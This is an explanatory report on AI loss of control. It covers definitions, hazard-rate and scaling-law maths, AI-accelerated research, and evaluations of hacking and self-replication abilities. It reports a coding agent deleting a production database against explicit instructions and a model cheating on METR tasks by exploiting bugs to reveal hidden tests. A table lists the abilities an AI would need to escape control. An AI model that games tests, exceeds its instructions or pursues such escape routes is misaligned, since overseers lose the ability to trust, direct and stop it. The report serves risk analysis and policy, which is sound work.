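# Compute scaling, loss of control and the hazard rate of AI catastrophe

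## Loss of control, hazard rates and thresholds

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) traces worry about this back to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) names Norbert Wiener among the early scientists who voiced it. Today the worry is usually about compute, the computation that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI models. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step. The argument is that more compute produces more capable models, which are harder to control, so the danger in any given month rises as compute grows. This argument combines several claims, and some of its key terms have more than one meaning.

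### What counts as losing control

Some definitions depend only on whether humans can still steer. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 independent experts. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the panel's first thematic brief, gives the definition in the opening sentence above, limited to autonomous systems. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models has almost the same test, which is whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.

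Other definitions add that recovery must be hard. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a review by an international group of experts, defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, instead requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible".

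The definitions differ greatly in practice. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a coding agent that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. Its users had failed to direct it reliably, so the case meets the European definition and, by the same reasoning, the UN panel's. It does not meet the narrower 2025 definition of the *International AI Safety Report*, because regaining control was simple. Loss of control is already fairly ordinary under the broad definitions, but Stix and colleagues thought it implausible in late 2025 that any system on the market qualified under the narrow one. A count of incidents under the broad definitions is therefore not an estimate of how often loss of control in the narrow sense will happen.

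Stix and colleagues respond by grading the outcomes. They use two scales: severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it is under way). Three bands result:

- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain. The wiped database would presumably go here.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage, and containment that is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
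- **Strict loss of control:** maximally severe and permanent, with human extinction as the standard case.

To set the boundaries, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. The lower boundary is about $1.4 billion of economic damage, an inflation-adjusted figure from a 2011 US government assessment of what makes an event national in scale. The upper boundary is existential catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The bands are useful vocabulary, but the graph behind them is weak. It uses one dollar estimate for both scales, so it cannot show an event that is mild but unstoppable, or severe but brief. And the least damaging of the 12 scenarios comes to $30 billion, so the Deviation band is empty. Stix and colleagues ask readers not to treat the boundaries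 as exact.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) pointed out that an irreversible loss of control over some AI systems is not necessarily catastrophic. For example, a program could copy itself faster than people delete it but do little else. Even a large-scale irreversible loss need not mean extinction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* includes futures in which people survive indefinitely at the margins. For arguments about a rate of catastrophe, the relevant event is the irreversible loss of humanity's control over its future, whether or not anyone survives.

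Loss of control can also be sudden or gradual. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) reports that the older literature mostly described a threshold event, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or doesn't. In the gradual version, people come to depend on AI systems, the systems drift, and humans drop out of the institutions that govern collective life, without any single threshold being crossed. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the sudden and gradual forms as two separate catastrophic risks. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their bands because its outcomes are so uncertain.

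Loss-of-control scenarios also differ in what the AI systems do. In the "active" scenarios of the *International AI Safety Report*, they behave in ways that undermine human control. In the "passive" ones, people hand over important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. This distinction is separate from the one between sudden and gradual loss of control. For example, trading programs could cause people to lose control of a market in an afternoon, even if no program worked against its owner. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that if disruption is severe enough, humans can lose control without any AI gaining it.

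### From a hazard rate to a probability

In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, and Chin uses the word that way for a model with dangerous capabilities. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which borrows its approach from models of environmental catastrophe, defines the hazard *rate*, by contrast, as the monthly chance of the catastrophe happening at a given moment, given that it has not happened before then. The condition is needed because an irreversible catastrophe can happen only once, so the rate for March applies only to futures in which it had not happened by the end of February.

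Add up the hazard rate over a period and the result is the cumulative hazard, *H*. To turn it into a probability, let $S$ be the chance of having come through so far and $\lambda$ the hazard rate. In a short stretch of time $dt$, that chance shrinks by the fraction $\lambda\,dt$, so $dS = -\lambda S\,dt$. Starting from $S = 1$, this gives $S = e^{-H}$, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is

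$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

A hazard rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and so a probability of catastrophe of $1 - e^{-0.12}$, or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each later month's 1 percent applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened. Conversely, a probability of 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of $\ln 4$, about 1.386, which would take eleven and a half years to accumulate at 1 percent a month.

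Cumulative hazard is useful mainly because it can be added across periods, whereas probabilities can't. At a steady 1 percent a month, the cumulative hazard grows by 0.12 every year, while the probability of catastrophe reaches 45 percent after five years, 70 percent after ten and 91 percent after twenty. If the rate never falls below some fixed floor, however low, the probability approaches 100 percent. But it doesn't if the rate starts at 1 percent a month and halves every year, even though the rate always stays above zero. The yearly contributions are then 0.12, 0.06, 0.03 and so on, which sum to 0.24, so the probability that the catastrophe *ever* happens is about 21 percent. The claim that disaster is only a matter of time therefore depends on how the rate behaves over the years, and can't be established just by showing that there is some risk every month.

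Insurers get hazard rates by counting deaths. Nobody can count irreversible losses of control over AI, so any hazard rate for them comes from someone's judgement or model.

### State hazard and step hazard

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished the danger of being in a situation from the danger of moving to a new one. A house with bad wiring is an example of the first kind, a state hazard. Each night that people sleep there adds to the chance of a fire, and two years in the house carry twice the cumulative hazard of one. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids, where a strike by 2030 is more likely than one by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen.

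A step risk comes from the transition itself. Someone who forages for mushrooms takes a risk each time they try an unfamiliar kind, however long they wait between tries. Waiting lowers the risk only if they use the time to study a field guide. As the EA Forum entry notes, a step risk therefore creates no general presumption for or against delay, whereas a state risk is a reason to leave the state soon.

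Writers have drawn the line between state risks and step risks in different places. For Bostrom, the state risk came largely from asteroids and other standing dangers in the world before advanced AI, and the step risk came from the arrival of AI that far exceeds human ability. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the book, reports that he judged the state risk low relative to the step risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) uses the same division and argues that risk spikes when the first superintelligence appears, then probably stops rising because either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence can prevent any others.

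*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* places both state and step hazards within AI development. State hazard comes from the models that developers have already built, and it adds up month after month even if nobody trains a stronger one. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are unknown, and it depends on how far the frontier moves, not how fast. This usage is easy to confuse with one in which state hazard comes from outside AI, and the two can have opposite implications for how quickly to develop it. State hazard from asteroids is a reason to hurry towards advanced AI, whereas more powerful models may well increase the state hazard from AI models already running. Arguments about compute mostly need the usage that places both hazards within AI development, and formal models of a slowdown separate the two because a pause affects them differently.

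### Three kinds of threshold

The word "threshold" also causes confusion. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three quantities for which a regulator or a company can set a threshold.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model. For example, the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, and puts stricter duties on its provider. Compute is easy to measure and developers can forecast it early, but it is a very imperfect proxy for danger. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny.

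A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer must add safeguards before going ahead. Capability means how well a model does a range of tasks, regardless of whether it is inclined or allowed to do them. Capability tracks danger better than compute does, and evaluators can test for it, though this takes more effort than counting operations.

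A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, the risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Both are rates per unit of time, much like a monthly hazard rate. A threshold that limits a developer's risk of causing an AI catastrophe is usually called a risk ceiling.

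Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the most principled of the three and the hardest to apply, because estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. They advise companies to define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

People also use "capability threshold" to mean a level of capability at which the danger itself changes, whether or not anyone has written a rule about it. This level may differ from the threshold in a company's policy. A company can revise its policy threshold without affecting the level at which a model becomes able to evade its operators.

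### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the argument from computing power to catastrophe looks like this:

1. **Compute raises capability.** Developers who spend more computation get models that do more tasks and do them better.
2. **Capability supplies the means.** At some level, the things a model can do include what it takes to escape human control and stay out of reach.
3. **Some capable systems will be inclined to use those means.** Training will leave them with goals or habits that conflict with what their developers intended.
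4. **They will have the opportunity.** People will run them with enough access, permissions and connections to make an escape possible.
5. **Protection will not keep up.** Safety research, monitoring, limits on deployment and law will not lower the danger as fast as everything else raises it.

Others divide the middle of this chain in much the same way. In a press release from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chair Yoshua Bengio lists three conditions for loss of control, which correspond to the third, second and fourth premises: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. The panel holds that all three were present in an incident in the summer of 2026, but its brief on that incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, does not estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control. The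 *International AI Safety Report* likewise treats whether AI systems will have control-undermining capabilities and whether they would use them as separate questions. Stix and colleagues focus on opportunity because they consider capabilities and inclinations still too poorly understood to base policy on. As for protection, the panel wrote in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026 that reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous systems are lacking, but this does not show whether protection is catching up with capabilities or falling further behind.

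The third premise applies only to the active form of loss of control. The passive form does not require any system to be inclined to escape, and Stix and colleagues add that a malfunction in a badly placed system could cause a loss of control even if researchers had solved misalignment. Someone who rejects the third premise therefore still has to address the passive form and malfunctions.

Even if each of the five premises is true at some time, they show only that a catastrophe could happen. A hazard-rate argument has a stronger conclusion, that the danger per month rises with capability. For that to follow, the same system must have the means, the inclination and the opportunity in the same month, and this must remain true as developers replace one generation of models with the next. If the most capable models were closely guarded and the widely connected ones were too weak to escape, the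 second and fourth premises could each be true while the hazard rate stayed low.

The fifth premise is also about speed. Suppose, for illustration, that the hazard rate without any protection would double every year. If protection removes half of it after one year, three quarters after two and seven eighths after three, the remaining rate stays constant. The remaining rate falls if protection improves faster than that, even as compute and capability keep growing, and rises if protection improves more slowly, even though it is still improving every year. A constant rate still adds the same amount to the cumulative hazard each year.

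## How compute turns into capability

Researchers first measured the link between compute and capability in prediction errors. A developer trains a language model by making it predict the next piece of a text, over and over, and the *loss* measures how bad the predictions are. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the loss falls as a power of the training compute $C$, provided the developer chooses the size of the model well:

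$$L(C) \propto C^{-0.05}.$$

Increasing compute tenfold reduces the loss by about 11 percent (a factor of $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$), and reducing it by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the law in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their version has a floor, since even a perfect model couldn't predict every word that people write:

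$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. If a developer divides extra compute between the two to minimize loss, the part of the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-0.15}$, so ten times the compute removes about 30 percent of it. For the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, this would lower the total loss by only 4 percent, from 1.94 to 1.86. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) still treat the formula as the basic model of training in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

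Neither law predicts what a model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a 4 percent improvement could come from slightly better predictions everywhere or much better predictions on the few passages that require, say, arithmetic. The ability to do a task with many steps can also seem to appear suddenly, even when the model improves gradually at each step. If a task takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the task 0.6 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it finishes 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent it finishes 90 percent of the time. To predict when the ability would appear, a forecaster would need to know how the loss relates to reliability on each step, how many steps there are and whether the model can recover from its errors. Evading human control is presumably a task with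 many steps, so a smooth scaling law is not enough to predict when models will be able to do it.

### Where the growth comes from

Developers can improve a model by using more training compute or by finding better algorithms, which reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold.

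The largest training runs have in fact grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Estimates for algorithms vary much more. Cunningham and colleagues collected these figures from earlier work:

| What grows | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute, since 2010 | 4–5× |
| Worldwide AI computing capacity | 3.3× |
| Algorithmic efficiency, initial training on text | 3× |
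| The same, allowing for the scale of the model | 1.5× at small scale, 2.5× at the frontier |
| Algorithmic efficiency, the whole training process | 3.5× or 10×, depending on the study |

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives higher estimates of algorithmic progress than earlier work, though they are broadly consistent with it. Estimates vary so widely because nobody observes algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers usually estimate how much of the improvement comes from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. Any error about compute therefore distorts the estimate for algorithms, and compute estimates have been unreliable for models released since 2024.

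If efficiency triples each year, which is a middling estimate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A freeze on training compute would therefore slow the growth of capability without stopping it, and a legal compute threshold would let through stronger models every year. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, because open models that run on a personal computer are close behind the frontier.

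Reinforcement learning is the third source of growth. After the initial training on text, called pre-training, the model attempts problems, often ones with checkable answers, and the developer's software reinforces whatever worked. This is part of post-training, which used to take about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. Around September 2024 researchers found ways to scale up post-training, and Epoch AI estimates that these methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold at the same performance. In Epoch's example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as an earlier model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

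Developers and users can also use more compute at run time, by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies of it. Two systems built on the same model can therefore differ a good deal in what they get done. Counts of training operations don't include this run-time compute.

### GPT-5 and the trouble with counting training compute

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows that training compute alone can be a misleading measure of capability. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Continuing that pattern would have taken about 10²⁷ operations of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Instead, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, and still beat it at coding, search and many other useful tasks.

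Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. The new post-training methods were giving better returns than more pre-training, but applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more experiments and data than OpenAI could manage before its competitors acted. So it applied them to a smaller model.

This doesn't mean that pre-training had stopped working. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of each other, so that algorithms would have changed little between them. He used the trend to extrapolate from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which had ten times the pre-training compute, and found that GPT-4.5 did as well as predicted or better. But OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare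 and Prunkl, likewise attributes the 2025 gains in mathematics and science largely to something other than larger training runs.

GPT-5 also looks less anomalous if "compute" means all the compute a developer uses for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the total probably grew even though the final run shrank. The premise that compute raises capability still holds if it refers to the total, but regulators and outside researchers mostly try to measure the final run.

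Epoch AI expected the next flagship model to return to larger training runs. This is hard to check because no public estimates of training compute appear to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026. The link between compute and capability for those models is therefore extrapolated from older, more open ones.

### What researchers measure instead

Because compute is only a rough guide to capability, researchers increasingly measure capability itself. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Ho and colleagues built the underlying method, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark together with the capability of each model, so it can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. The method assumes nothing about how capability depends on time or compute, so researchers can use the index to test whether compute matters without assuming the answer.

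The index rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope of about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm, so ten times the training compute goes with about 15 more points. If algorithmic gains work like extra compute, fifteenfold growth in effective compute is worth about 18 points. Any forecast of capability from compute therefore also depends on the rate of algorithmic gains, which is uncertain. With a fivefold rise in training compute, the low estimate for algorithms (1.5× a year) would give about 13 points and the high estimate (10× a year) about 25.

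The other common measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on software and research tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used more long tasks and found a similar doubling time of 196 days over the whole period. But the estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, as the LessWrong post *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* noted. Doubling every 131 days means almost sevenfold growth in a year, compared with 3.6-fold at 196 days.

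The measure then ran out of hard tasks. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, called the benchmark nearly saturated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It may also measure a new model late or not at all because its capacity is limited, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated so often by exploiting bugs, for instance to reveal hidden tests, that its horizon depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

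Another objection is that the tasks are too neat. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that real work often involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the job was done well. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, went further and argued that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons than the charts do, and that the gap is widening.

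Naam seems to be right that METR's charts overstate the length of task AI agents can manage. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded in October on 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This implies a 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, of perhaps three hours. METR's estimate for a model released eight months earlier was four times as long. The OpenAI results fit METR's charts better on growth. Agents did better in October on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35 percent) than they had in March on two-to-four-hour tasks (23 percent). If the mix of tasks stayed similar, the length of task they could manage at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend. Naam's case for slow growth uses a stricter standard of 80 percent success, and a model's 50% horizon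 can grow a lot while the model remains too unreliable to meet that standard.

### AI systems doing AI research

The agents in OpenAI's figures were doing AI research, so AI capability now contributes to its own growth. People call the strong form of this *recursive self-improvement*. If the feedback is strong enough, capability could keep accelerating without extra compute, and the first premise would matter much less.

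Cunningham and colleagues worked out how strong it would have to be. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which add to the research effort, which produces better algorithms. Acceleration is *self-sustaining* if growth keeps speeding up while outside inputs, such as human researchers and chips, stay fixed. In their model this requires

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times r \times 6.5 > 1,$$

where $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, $r$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and 6.5 is the slope of the index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the first ratio is 1. Then $r$ has to exceed $1/6.5$, or about 15 percent per point.

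To estimate the actual return per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported being about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, well short of 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also casts doubt on it. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the return per point to be rising.

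The conclusion is sensitive to its inputs, however. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the paper's table, while research effort still triples, the first ratio becomes 2.1 and the required return drops to about 7 percent, so the 9 percent return would be enough. With a twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the return is only 4 percent, which is too low at either rate of efficiency growth. The calculation shows which quantities matter, but they aren't known well enough to tell whether AI research meets the required return.

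Newer evidence comes from inside Anthropic. The company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it said its models hadn't reached this, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks ending in late October and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, growth since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using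 AI to speed up its own development?*.

METR attributed about 80 percent of the speedup to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. It was confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in training compute. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speedup, but Rodriguez reports that METR didn't think these could explain why it had lasted.

Outsiders can't check the 80 percent because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warnings that the index covers easily verified tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look faster by comparison. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index leans more towards coding than Epoch's does. Cunningham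 and colleagues had already raised the possibility of an acceleration confined to software, mathematics and similar work. That would be disappointing for the economy but not very reassuring about loss of control, since a system trying to evade its operators would need software skills above all.

A doubled pace also need not be self-sustaining. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), feedback becomes self-amplifying when it outweighs the growing difficulty of further research. That threshold isn't tied to a particular level of capability, and a system can cross it before anyone sees an acceleration. At both companies, people still run the research. METR found AI working mainly as an assistant, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on METR's conclusion that AI can't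 yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

The feedback still depends on compute. AI systems that do research run on chips, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Testing new ideas also takes compute. METR has tried to express all these costs in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which six models each had up to $10,000 to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised heavily. Humans needed roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of improvement. The two best models managed about 1 and 1.5 percent, and no model remained cheaper than humans beyond about $3,300 of spending. The test covered one narrow task and its human baseline is very uncertain, but it suggests that AI labour was still hitting diminishing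 returns early.

Some algorithms may also help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals $\min(A, T) \times T$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $T$ is training compute. Once $A$ exceeds $T$, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. But researchers may have found such algorithms because they expected larger training runs, and might find different ones if compute stopped growing.

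### If compute growth slows

The compute used in the largest training runs can't keep growing at its recent rate forever. It grows fivefold a year while the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, so the largest run's share of that capacity grows about 1.5-fold a year. If a company's computing capacity grew at the world rate and its final training runs started at 10 percent of its research compute, those runs would take between five and six years to use all of it. Limits on power or money, or local opposition, could slow growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local pushback.

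Reinforcement learning has a nearer limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale its compute tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and after that each further increase would cost as much as enlarging the whole training budget. Training environments and high-quality data may also run short. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted for this reason that time horizons would go back to growing more slowly in 2026 or 2027. At Anthropic, at least, progress hadn't slowed by October 2026, and METR saw no major bottleneck for the following 12 months, though with little confidence.

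Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimated how slower compute growth would affect AI time horizons in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on experimental compute and gets harder as the easy ideas run out. Under these assumptions, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, it follows that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the horizon.

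Researchers tested part of this by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms are the same. A single slope between log compute and log horizon explained about 91 percent of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, or 95 percent after they corrected for how well each model balanced size and data. They don't consider the result decisive, because it covers only two families and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

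They then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, models reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 percent reliability the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for longer tasks because the slowdown has more time to take effect before models can do them. If the hazard comes mainly from systems that can carry out long projects unaided, slower compute growth would postpone it considerably.

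But the model assumes that AI labour cannot replace compute as the main input to research. METR found that progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which is evidence against strict proportionality. The evidence is not conclusive, because Whitfill and colleagues also count experimental compute, and Anthropic's redactions hide how quickly that grew. If AI labour partly replaces experiments, a compute slowdown would delay AI progress less than they project.

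## Which capabilities loss of control would need, and what has been measured

The second premise is about the particular abilities a model would need to escape human control. A model could be excellent at mathematics while lacking several of them, so a longer time horizon or a higher index score doesn't by itself mean that it could escape. The active form of irreversible loss of control seems to require six abilities, none of which is needed for the passive form, in which people hand over control themselves.

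| Ability | What would probably be enough |
|---|---|
| Long work without help | Ordinary professional skill, kept up for months. Many short-lived copies that pass on their work could replace one that never fails. |
| Breaking into systems | The skill of a good human attacker, against most organisations. Defenders with equally good AI would raise the bar. |
| Obtaining money and compute | Ordinary skill, since human criminals manage both. It has to be cheap, because each copy must bring in more than it costs to run. |
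| Copying itself and surviving removal | Little skill to copy, once a system has its own weights (the file that holds its parameters). Surviving a determined worldwide search might take more than any human group has managed. |
| Persuading people | A fraudster's skill, tried on enough people, to find a few helpers. Talking governments out of a shutdown would take far more. |
| Coordinating many copies | Ordinary skill in each copy, if the group as a whole works faster or on a larger scale than human organisations do. |

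These are rough judgements, since nobody has seen an irreversible loss of control. In most rows, repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. If each attempt at an attack costs $200 and one in 100 works, a success costs $20,000 on average, which is little for a well-funded attacker. A high failure rate is therefore reassuring only if failures have consequences for the attacker, such as alerting the defenders.

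### Breaking into systems

Researchers have measured this ability better than the other five. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, builds simulated corporate networks for models to attack. An attack on one of them, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

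*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (AISI, 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two Mythos versions could be luck, but the newer one also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens. Performance was still rising at that point, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

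The networks were easy targets in some respects. AISI told the models to attack and gave them network access at the start. Nobody defended the networks, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The missing penalty matters a good deal for loss of control, because a system that sets off alarms while escaping gives people a reason to shut it down.

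AISI also tracks a time horizon for short hacking tasks, measured at 80 percent success. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

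So AISI spent five months on a harder network called Zero Energy, in which the model has to obtain the system administrator's encrypted password. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* (2026), drawing on The Guardian's reporting, says OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI had expected the defences to last at least a few months. The previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, also succeeded every time but much more slowly, and earlier OpenAI models never did. An attempt took 15 hours on average and cost about $168.

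This is good evidence that break-ins of this kind have become cheap. At the average price, a thousand attempts would cost less than many companies pay one security specialist. But Zero Energy was smaller and simpler than a real corporate network, with no cloud services or real users. It also had no security team watching for attacks, so the test couldn't show whether the model would have gone unnoticed. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that restrict the public version. However, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought the network was probably better protected than many real ones. OpenAI rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety framework, as Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

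Abilities like these soon spread beyond a few companies. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 whose parameters anyone can download, was four to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. The gap for models released between January and September 2025 had been six to ten months. An open-weight model's weights would not have to be stolen for it to run outside its developer's control, and no single company can switch off every copy.

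### Copying itself and finding somewhere to run

AISI has tested self-replication by breaking it into parts, such as renting servers, obtaining model weights and setting up copies that keep running. The best models' success rate on these tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025. Models did well at renting servers and copying weights that had only simple protection, but struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that keep running.

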